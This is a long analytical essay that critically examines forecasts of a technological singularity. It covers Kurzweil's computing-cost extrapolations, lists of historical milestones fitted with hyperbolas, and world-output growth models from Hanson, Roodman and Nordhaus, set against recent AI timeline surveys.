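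Kurzweil defended his forecasts in 2001 by arguing that even large errors hardly matter when growth is exponential, since an error of a factor of 100 shifts the date by only about six years. This is true if computing per dollar doubles every year or faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI chips was improving by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, one doubling takes 2.6 years and a factor of 100 takes more than 17.

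Epoch's slower rate delays the larger target much more than the smaller one. Starting from Kurzweil's figure for 2023, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2076 if the doubling time stayed at 16 months, and in about 2127 at Epoch's rate. *Halfway to the Singularity* projects 10¹⁹ at most by 2045, and more likely 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶.

None of this rules out a singularity in 2045. If $1,000 buys 10¹⁹ calculations per second by then and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines will have a hundred times the capacity of all human brains, using his higher estimate of brain capacity. That might be enough for a singularity. But without the billionfold threshold, the price data don't support 2045 any more than 2035 or 2060.

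### Paul Allen and the complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near, mainly because of the software it would require. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their case, programmers could get human-level software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the scientific understanding needed was very unlikely to come by 2045 unless research sped up enormously.

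They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). This is similar to Thorstad's point about easy discoveries running out, applied to neuroscience.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book whose title he mocked and had cited only the 2001 essay. His main reply was that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen thought. The genome, which contains that design, compresses to about 50 million bytes, far too few to specify every connection separately. Much of the brain must therefore repeat the same patterns, and learning fills in the details. He also argued that software does improve. On one planning problem, computers had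 become 43 million times faster in 15 years, about 1,000-fold from better processors and 43,000-fold from better algorithms.

The genome argument is a good argument against the claim that scientists must understand every circuit one by one. It doesn't show that they will find the repeated pattern by a given date, because a short program can be very hard to discover. We also can't learn much about intelligence from one planning problem.

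Later developments fit neither man's expectations very well. Developers built large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, by training big neural networks on enormous amounts of text, with little help from detailed neuroscience. Allen was right that brain science would not deliver the software soon, but he overestimated its importance, because his third route needed much less of it than he supposed. Kurzweil had called reverse engineering of the brain the "most compelling scenario" and expected tiny robots to scan it from inside by 2030. But he deserves some credit for mentioning in the same essay the training of neural networks to understand language, and for predicting that computers would learn by reading in the 2010s.

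### How much intelligence more computing buys

Even with suitable software, a thousand times more computing power need not produce a thousand times more intelligence. Thorstad's point that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains comes from Neil Thompson and colleagues' *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). But they also found that computing power accounted for 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in the five fields they examined, from chess to oil exploration.

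If intelligence also makes only linear gains, Kurzweil's billionfold increase amounts to 30 equal steps, one for each doubling. That is a little more than half the number of doublings between 1939 and 2023. The change could not be called a billionfold rise in intelligence, though it could still be enormous, and the caveat about scales applies here as it did to chess ratings.

Language models show diminishing returns to computing power, but this may not matter much. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a tenfold increase in training compute reduced a model's prediction error by only about a tenth. However, the improvement was very regular, and modest reductions in error came with large gains in usefulness. In the Bessemer interview, the investor Talia Goldberg recalled that OpenAI's GPT-2 "wasn't very useful", but that performance became remarkable as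 the company added computing power and data.

Kurzweil's best example of hardware holding back a good idea is the neural network. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who pioneered it, told Kurzweil that extra layers would probably overcome the limits of his one-layer machine, but Rosenblatt had not tried this and died in 1971. Networks with many layers became practical only in the mid-2010s. Kurzweil calculates that computing per dollar rose about 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. This is decent evidence that these networks needed cheap computing, though people learned which old idea it would make practical only afterward.

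Epoch estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has since grown four- to fivefold a year. Improvement in performance per dollar, at 30 per cent a year, explains only about a sixth of that growth on a logarithmic scale, or a third at Kurzweil's faster rate. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. The law of accelerating returns allows for rising investment, but a chart of what $1,000 buys doesn't show growth in total spending. Spending can't grow several times faster than the economy forever, so this source of progress could slow even if chips keep getting cheaper.

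By 2024 Kurzweil no longer regarded hardware as the main constraint. Asked what human-level AI still needed, he told Bessemer Venture Partners, "I think we have the calculations. We don't have the data."

### The 2029 date beside other forecasts

When Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date, it was much earlier than experts expected. He recalls a conference at Stanford where the average guess was a hundred years away, and a 2018 survey of AI experts still gave a date of about 2060. Forecasts have since moved much closer to his. In May 2022, he writes, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus "exactly agreed with me on the 2029 date", and it later fell as low as 2026.

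However, Metaculus has more than one question, and those dates seem to belong to the easier one. It concerns a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer questions that need common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. In late July 2026 the forecast for this was August 2028. The harder question requires a system to pass a long Turing test with expert judges, score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a model car from instructions. The forecast for that was October 2032.

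The Forecasting Research Institute has a stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The institute has also warned that, judging by recent test results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

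*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in late 2023. On average, the researchers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116 that machines would be able to take over every occupation. These events are nearly the same, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that the question's wording strongly influenced the answers. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

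Kurzweil's definition covers several of these. If by 2029 he means a machine that most judges would take for a person in conversation, the date looks reasonable and may even be late. If he means a machine that can do anything a person can, including physical work, 2029 is earlier than the central estimates for all the more demanding definitions above, which range from 2032 to 2116. His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on the Turing test, which has stricter rules than usual, should at least produce a clear winner.

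His record suggests some caution. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes two reviews in which volunteers on the website LessWrong assessed predictions he made in 1999. They judged 42 per cent of 172 predictions for 2009 true and 46 per cent false. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24 per cent true and 67 per cent false. Many of the predictions judged false for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed.

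If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a date that most experts thought absurd, though the arrival would be weaker support for his method. By his 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power and his current doubling time, $1,000 will not buy as much computing power as one human brain until about 2031. Allowing the same six years for software puts human-level AI in about 2037, but he kept the 2029 date. His general expectation that much cheaper computing would make machine intelligence possible within a few decades has held up better than the rest of his reasoning, but it was never precise enough to predict a specific year.

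## Lists of historical milestones that converge on a date

Kurzweil based his dates on the price of computing, but his best-known chart of accelerating history, "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near*, instead plots major events in the history of life and technology. The gaps between these events shrink towards the present. The physicists Theodore Modis, in Geneva, and Alexander Panov, in Moscow, drew up similar lists at about the same time.

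To make such a chart, a forecaster lists the events, calculates the gap between each event and the next, and plots that gap against how long ago the earlier event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so a billion years fits on the same page as a decade. The table shows the calculation for six events on Modis's list, with the year 2000 as the present.

| Event | Years before 2000 | Next event on the list | Gap in years | Gap as a share of the time before 2000 |
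|---|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | Cambrian explosion | 570 million | 57% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | *Homo sapiens* | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Rock art | 35,800 | Techniques for starting fire | 16,600 | 46% |
| Writing and the wheel | 4,907 | Greek democracy | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance and printing | 539 | Industrial revolution | 314 | 58% |
| Radio, cars and aeroplanes | 100 | DNA, transistor and nuclear energy | 50 | 50% |

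The gap between milestones falls from 570 million years to 50 years, but in every row it is between 46 and 75 per cent of the time left before 2000. This gives a nearly straight line on the chart. If every gap were half the time left before some date, infinitely many events would fit before that date, as in Solomonoff's model of ever shorter doublings.

The line on Kurzweil's "Countdown" chart stopped about thirty years before he published it. Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, extended the line to the present and found that it implied major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called this extension "utterly invalid", because an axis that measures time before the present cannot run into the future. He said that the chart shows only that change has accelerated. Despite its title, the chart gives no date,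 and it may not show acceleration either.

### Modis's thirteen lists

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists of milestones. The lists included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and one by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis sorted the dates into 28 clusters and took the peak of each as a "canonical" milestone.

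He wanted to measure complexity, though he admitted that it had no satisfactory definition. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then inversely proportional to the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, complexity grows faster whenever the listed milestones are closer together, whatever the milestones are.

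Modis fitted two curves to these figures, using the milestones' order instead of their dates. On the exponential curve, each gap is about 0.47 times the previous one. The next milestone would come after 13.4 years, the one after that 6.3 years later, then 3.0, then 1.4, and all future milestones would fit into less than 26 years. A curve that is exponential in the milestone's number is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time, which may be why writers use both terms for this pattern. On the logistic curve, complexity grew fastest around 1990, and the next milestones would come around 2038, 2083 and 2152.

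Modis chose the logistic, partly because it had a confidence level of 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the exponential. Each percentage is the chance that a correct curve would fit at least this badly, so the test rules out neither curve. He also thought the exponential defied common sense, because it implied that people alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that could ever take place. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he still preferred the logistic but wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

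### Korotayev's two hyperbolas

The most careful case for a date comes from Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted each gap into a rate, y, by dividing one by the gap. He then looked for the blow-up date that gave the best fit. For the list that Kurzweil took from Modis, he found

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

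and for Panov's list

y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

where t is the calendar year. The first formula means that each gap is a little under half the time left until 2029. The fit statistic R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, is 0.9989 for the first and 0.9991 for the second. An ordinary exponential in calendar time manages only 0.2755 on the first list, as Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reports. He also points out that the 1960 population curve has the same form and nearly the same date, though he puts the match in dates down largely to coincidence.

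Anyone can reproduce the first R² from Modis's dates by taking logarithms of the rates. But R² hardly favours 2029 over other dates. It is 0.9986 if the blow-up is moved to 2000, and still 0.998 if it is moved to 2100. The gaps between milestones shrink from six billion years to 45 years, so any curve that roughly follows this decline will account for nearly all the variation.

Most of the evidence for 2029 in particular comes from one gap, the 45 years between the DNA and transistor milestone and the Internet milestone. Without that gap, the best-fitting date falls within about ten years of 2000, the year Modis took as the present.

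Korotayev reads 2029 as a turning point after which change slows down, and doesn't expect technology to speed up without limit then. He compares the date with the population curve's doomsday, which turned out to mark the end of a trend. He thinks this slowdown began in the early 1970s. Panov's calculation put the singularity in 2004, and he went on to study the slowing growth of science and technology.

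The hyperbola fits almost perfectly to the end of the list, which is a problem for this reading. If acceleration ended in the early 1970s, a list that runs into the 1990s should show it. Such lists are apparently too coarse to reveal the change that Korotayev considers most important.

### A river that floods every ten years

A hypothetical river has flooded at a steady rate of once every ten years for 10,000 years. A local historian wants a short list of floods that covers the whole period and includes some that readers remember. She picks those of 10,000, 5,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500, 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 years ago.

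The gaps on her list are 5,000, 3,000, 1,000, 500, 300, 100, 50, 30 and 10 years. Each is 50 or 60 per cent of the time from the earlier flood to the present, much like the gaps on Modis's list. On logarithmic axes they form a nearly straight line, with an R² of 0.998, and the blow-up date is the day she made the list, but all the acceleration comes from her choice of floods.

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the general proof. If events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, the ratio between one event's age and the next event's age is constant, so the gap between them is a constant fraction of the age, which is the pattern on the charts. The post suggests that list-makers choose events this way because recent ones interest them more. Someone in 1600 would have found as many momentous events in the previous century as we find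 in ours, but today's lists include only the Reformation from that century.

Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, similarly argues that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. This assumes that its maker would have included recent events as readily as we do, which seems likely but is hard to test. The closest thing to a test is to look at earlier attempts. Korotayev mentions that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams got 1921 from one calculation and 2025 from another. Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 in 2001, and Panov first presented his work in 2003. Three of these four dates are within about twenty years of when each author was writing, and the exception is 2025.

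Logarithmic axes also make errors look small. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) notes that doubling or halving a value barely moves its point on such a chart, so it is fairly easy to get what looks like a straight line.

Modis's method partly builds in the even spacing of his milestones. He sorted his 302 dates into time buckets that get logarithmically wider towards the past, and chose the widths so that each bucket would catch one cluster. He then used the peaks of those clusters as his milestones. This procedure would push almost any large collection of dates towards a straight line.

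History has clearly accelerated in some respects, since people have invented more in the past two centuries than in the Stone Age. But the charts would look much the same whether or not it had, so they are very weak evidence of how fast it accelerated.

### Do independent lists agree?

Korotayev also had serious doubts about these lists, and he objects to the choice and dating of many of the events. He began to take the lists seriously when two of them, by Modis and Panov, gave almost the same equation. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and had no sources in common. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were Russian works and 9 were Russian translations. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists.

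In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), Nazaretyan writes that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a crucial turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that neither the Australian, Graeme Snooks, nor the American, Kurzweil, calculated a date from such a curve.

Kurzweil's data were not independent either. Modis says Kurzweil took them from two of Modis's articles and reached "15 independent sources" by counting the average of thirteen of the lists as another list. Modis also admits that his lists overlapped. He supplied the dates for Boyer's list, and the other lists heavily influenced both Boyer's list and his own. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis added his own list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century, so the most recent points,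 which matter most for the date, depend largely on one person's judgement.

Panov's list is separate, but he could have used different books and still spaced his events in the same way. His list has 18 steps between the origin of life four billion years ago and the information revolution of 1950. If those steps were even on a logarithmic scale, each event would be 2.75 times as close to the year 2000 as the one before. Panov calculated that his intervals shrink by a factor of 2.67, which is close to the mathematical constant e, or 2.718. He left open whether this closeness meant anything, but the number of events he chose seems enough to explain it.

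Modis's and Panov's lists give similar blow-up dates because both include an event in about 1950 and end in the 1990s, Modis's with the Internet and Panov's with the collapse of the communist bloc. The last gap, which affects the blow-up date most, is 45 years in Modis's list and 41 in Panov's.

Both lists also follow the human line of descent. From 55 million years ago on, every milestone on Modis's list concerns primates. A list for the ancestors of cattle would have the same early events but quite different later ones.

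Population growth offers a better argument that the acceleration is real. Korotayev cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between successive events in the human part of Panov's list, while the gaps between events shrank by about the same factor. This is roughly what we would expect if more people have more ideas, as Kremer argued, and in that case some of the acceleration in human history is probably real. But population growth can't explain why dinosaurs and flowering plants lie on the same line. The argument also suggests that the acceleration should have faded when population growth did, unless machines have since taken over the inventing.

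### Modis's forecasts since 2002

By Modis's own count, the exponential version of his forecast has failed. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he noted that it implied more milestones in 2025 than in the twentieth century, and that some of the milestones it predicted were already overdue. His later update of the 2002 forecast counts from his Internet milestone in 1995. From that date, the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The logistic version put the next milestone in about 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

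Modis's logistic forecast put the next milestone in 2033, but Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counts AI as the latest milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet, and expects another in 2050–2052. AI therefore arrived at least eight years earlier than his logistic forecast and well after the exponential one. The gap between the Internet and AI is at most thirty years, shorter than the 45-year gap before it, so his own measure doesn't yet show the slowdown he predicted. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still maintains that the milestones from fire to AI fit a bell-shaped curve and that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow.

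One new event is weak evidence for choosing between the curves, especially when the forecaster also decides whether it counts. Someone who favored the exponential curve could have nominated the smartphone as the milestone for 2008. A fair test would need judges who agreed in advance on what makes a milestone and did not know which dates each curve predicted.

### From milestones to machines

No event on these lists measures machine intelligence. The transistor shares a single entry on Modis's list with DNA and nuclear energy. The curves describe how often important events happen. Even if the hyperbola held until 2029, it would imply that these events would come faster and faster, but we could not infer from it what they would be.

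Kurzweil connects the chart to machine intelligence with a separate argument. He sees technology as a continuation of the biological evolution that produced human intelligence, and expects the process to speed up enormously once people understand that intelligence and extend it with computers. This may be right, but the chart does not reduce the evidence the argument needs about brains, software and computing power.

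Boyer's list shows how little past milestones settle about what comes next. It originally ended with two future milestones, one in which human activities devastate other species and the environment and one in which humans disappear. Modis left both out of his analysis as "futuristic".

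## World economic output as a sign of a coming singularity

Gross world product, the usual measure of world economic output, adds up the value of everything people produce in a year, so it doesn't depend on someone's view of what was important, as a list of milestones does. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

Two forecasters have extended this record into the future. Robin Hanson, who led the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, sees a few long eras of steady growth, with a lasting change in the growth rate from each era to the next. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), fitted a single process that tends to accelerate throughout. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if growth comes in eras, the economy may grow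 more slowly in the near future than a continuous curve suggests, but could later switch to a much faster rate.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three exponential growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. His preferred formula lets successive modes overlap, so the change between them can be sharp or gradual. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains before humans existed. The speed-ups in the table follow from his doubling times.

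| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

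The three speed-ups look similar, but one involves brain growth, which Hanson cautioned isn't directly comparable with growth in economic output. That leaves two transitions, a very small sample from which to predict a third. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

The forecast that output will double in two weeks also depends on treating the industrial revolution as one transition. Hanson's alternative model, which adds four exponentials together, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent for the preferred model. It divides the industrial era into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, so the last two speed-ups were only about 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next speed-up resembles either of these, output will double in about one year or four years,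 which would still be extraordinary but much slower than two weeks.

Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it dated the shift to industry 40 years too late.

The world economy has not yet doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's preferred model, growth slowly approaches that rate and should have been about halfway there by 2020, at 5.7 per cent a year. Between 2000 and 2019, the economy grew by about 3.7 per cent a year. DeLong's series, which Hanson used, includes an allowance for better products that would add roughly 0.7 points, but this still leaves a clear shortfall. The 6.3 years from which Hanson calculated the next doubling time is therefore partly a forecast itself, and so far it looks too optimistic.

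Hanson later used rounder figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Output doubled every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 among farmers and every 15 in the industrial era. He concluded from speed-ups of 250 and 60 that the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives about three weeks and three months. His range fits the older 6.3-year doubling time better.

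The date is even less certain than the speed. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets 2072 by comparing industry with the sixteen doublings of brain size. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. He later restated the forecast in *Testing My Growth Model*, predicting that within a century or so the economy would shift, over about five years, to doubling every month or faster.

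### Why Hanson expects machines to start the next mode

Hanson's growth figures contain no measure of machine intelligence, so he needed a separate argument for what might start a new growth mode. In the IEEE Spectrum article he argues that an improvement in one small sector couldn't start one. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of American output. But about two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect almost everything.

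He gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can make machine workers much faster than parents can raise and educate children. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a machine worker would fall at that rate too. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on developing computers, which would make them improve faster still.

This could happen without an intelligence explosion, because it would be enough for machines to do most important mental tasks as well as people do. Hanson thought the most likely route to such machines within a century was to scan and copy human brains. Developers built today's leading AI systems differently, but his economic argument would apply to any sufficiently cheap and capable machine.

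### Roodman's random hyperbola

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used the equation behind the 1960 population curve, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the total. He added random shocks and a constant drift to allow for depreciation. A shock that lowers output, such as a plague, also slows the growth that follows, so it can delay all later increases in output.

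His preferred data, in 1990 dollars, start in 10,000 BC, when four million people lived on 400 dollars a year each, or 1.6 billion dollars in total. They end in 2019, when world output was 73.6 trillion dollars. The best fit has a growth exponent p of 1.55, so growth is hyperbolic. Leaving aside the drift and the shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, presents twenty histories simulated with the fitted process, all starting in 10,000 BC. In one, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it still has not by AD 5000. When the process starts from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that randomness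 would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but it made almost no difference.

The probability of 1 in 10⁶⁹ applies only if the model is right. Roodman's range of 16 years allows for random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not for a wrong equation. The range for the 1960 population forecast had the same limitation.

Errors in the ancient data affect the date fairly little. When Roodman lowered or raised all the estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, the date moved only to 2050 or 2043. When he included three estimates from before 10,000 BC, it was 2041 or 2060, depending on how many recent years he used. An earlier fit by the physicists Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), gave 2052, plus or minus 10 years.

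Recent data have a larger effect. When Roodman ended his series at 2000, the median blow-up year was 2031, but with data up to 2019 it was 2047. Adding 19 years of data moved the forecast date 16 years later, which is what we would expect if growth had stopped accelerating.

Roodman repeatedly fitted his model of world output to the data up to some date and compared its forecast with the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulated paths, so the industrial revolution was a bigger change than earlier history would suggest. Since 1960 output has been lower than the model forecast, and the shortfall has tended to grow.

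Without its random shocks, Roodman's model has world output rising by two thirds between 2019 and 2026, and growing by about 9 per cent a year by the end of that period. At 3 per cent a year, which is closer to recent experience, output would have risen by less than a quarter. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, calculated that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. Growth would have to start accelerating soon to reach that rate in time.

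### Why steady growth needs explaining

Roodman still thinks dismissing the result would be a mistake. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for about two centuries, but he argues that economists have no equally simple theory of why. Robert Solow developed the standard model in the 1950s, and its growth is steady because he assumed that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates. If richer societies instead invest more in technology, as they generally do, the model becomes unstable.

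Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It invests that unit in each input, and all of them double. Twice as much labour, capital and skill doubles output, and technology that is twice as good doubles it again, so output is now 4. In the next generation the inputs rise from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. (The inputs go 1, 2, 6, 42, the same sequence as in Ord's example of improvement in rounds.)

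Explosive growth in such an economy need not last. Roodman added natural resources to the model that recover slowly but shrink as output grows. Output then shot up, used up the resources and collapsed. He thinks this shows that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, though he does not offer it as a forecast, because people would presumably change their behaviour. He names AI as the most plausible cause of another upward explosion.

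Davidson has a simpler explanation of why growth stopped accelerating. In the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires an exponentially growing number of researchers. Acceleration also requires greater wealth to lead to a larger population, and that link broke in the twentieth century. This is a good reason not to extrapolate Roodman's hyperbola unless machines can do the work of the additional researchers that acceleration would require.

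### Garfinkel's criticism of the ancient data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that growth was ever hyperbolic. He thinks growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but this could have been a one-off change. The older evidence is very poor. As far as he could tell, the figures Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much earlier book. Garfinkel also examined archaeological data, including radiocarbon dates, and found them at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth.

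The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted part of the criticism in a long reply. He used a simple calculation to show how much depends on the doubtful estimate of population in AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. Nobody believes this, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which is plausible, and the evidence of acceleration disappears.

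Christiano didn't think this helped the case for separate phases. Without the unreliable figures, we know less about whether growth accelerated before 1500, but we also lose evidence against acceleration. He preferred the hyperbola because it has fewer adjustable parameters and because three exponentials fit the better data since 1500 very badly. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a clean curve during a transition that lasted several centuries and included events like the spread of American crops to Europe and Asia.

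Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about how much weight to give historians' accounts. Garfinkel thinks foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that one equation is unlikely to cover them all. Early farmers mainly cleared land, bred better crops and acquired animals, while modern economies have fossil fuels and organised research. Christiano objected that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something explains why all those things changed together.

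Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, which corresponds to p = 2. Any p above 1 sends output to infinity in finite time, and Roodman's own estimate is only 1.55. Roodman is right about this, but Garfinkel's own regression on population up to 1700 gives a range for p of about 0.8 to 1.5, which includes ordinary exponential growth (p = 1). On those figures, we can't tell from the preindustrial data whether growth was accelerating.

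Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes, but argued that episodic growth can also lead to a singularity. If Hanson's next mode doubles output in days or weeks, the one after it might arrive within days and double output in seconds. This extrapolates from two or three transitions to five or more, and physical limits would presumably stop the acceleration before then.

*A note on historical economic growth*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems fair, since both sides agree that growth has sped up enormously at least once, so it could again. Christiano summed up his extrapolation as "maybe, maybe not", but thought even this differed importantly from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

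### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, looked for signs of a coming singularity in recent data instead of extending a curve from ancient history. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines a singularity as a boundary after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. He published the final version in a journal in 2021.

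The main question in his model is how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper, and growth can accelerate. If it is below 1, they spend a shrinking share, and the inputs that computers can't replace hold growth back.

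Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital gradually takes over the work and growth speeds up, even though the pace of innovation stays the same. Once capital does nearly everything, the growth rate grows exponentially. This is the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred, so output never becomes infinite at a definite date.

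Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as such an economy approaches its singularity. The table follows the summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Quantity | Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Falls faster and faster | No acceleration |
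| Capital compared with output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises until it dominates | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

Four of the six indicators Nordhaus examined moved away from a singularity. The other two moved toward one, but so slowly that he did not expect it before 2100.

His data end before the AI boom, so the results need updating. US productivity growth has picked up a little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour rose by 1.9 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. That is above the average of 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019 but below the average of 2.1 per cent since 1947, so it is a recovery from a weak period and not yet unusual growth. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter alone, but single quarters are too erratic to show a trend.

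Growth in total output had not broken its trend either. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, the only recent years in which the American economy grew by more than 3.5 per cent were 2004, during the housing bubble, and 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, February 2026) questions even the assumption of steady percentage growth. It finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, grows by roughly constant amounts across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, growth is 1 per cent at first but only half a per cent by the time productivity reaches 200. A singularity would require percentage growth to rise instead. A technology that changed how people do research could break the pattern of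 constant gains, as it could any other pattern.

Recent investment in information technology suggests that information capital's share is rising faster than when Nordhaus wrote. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. This exaggerates the contribution to domestic production, because companies import much of the equipment. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a boom in spending raises their share of the total capital stock more slowly than it raises their share of new investment.

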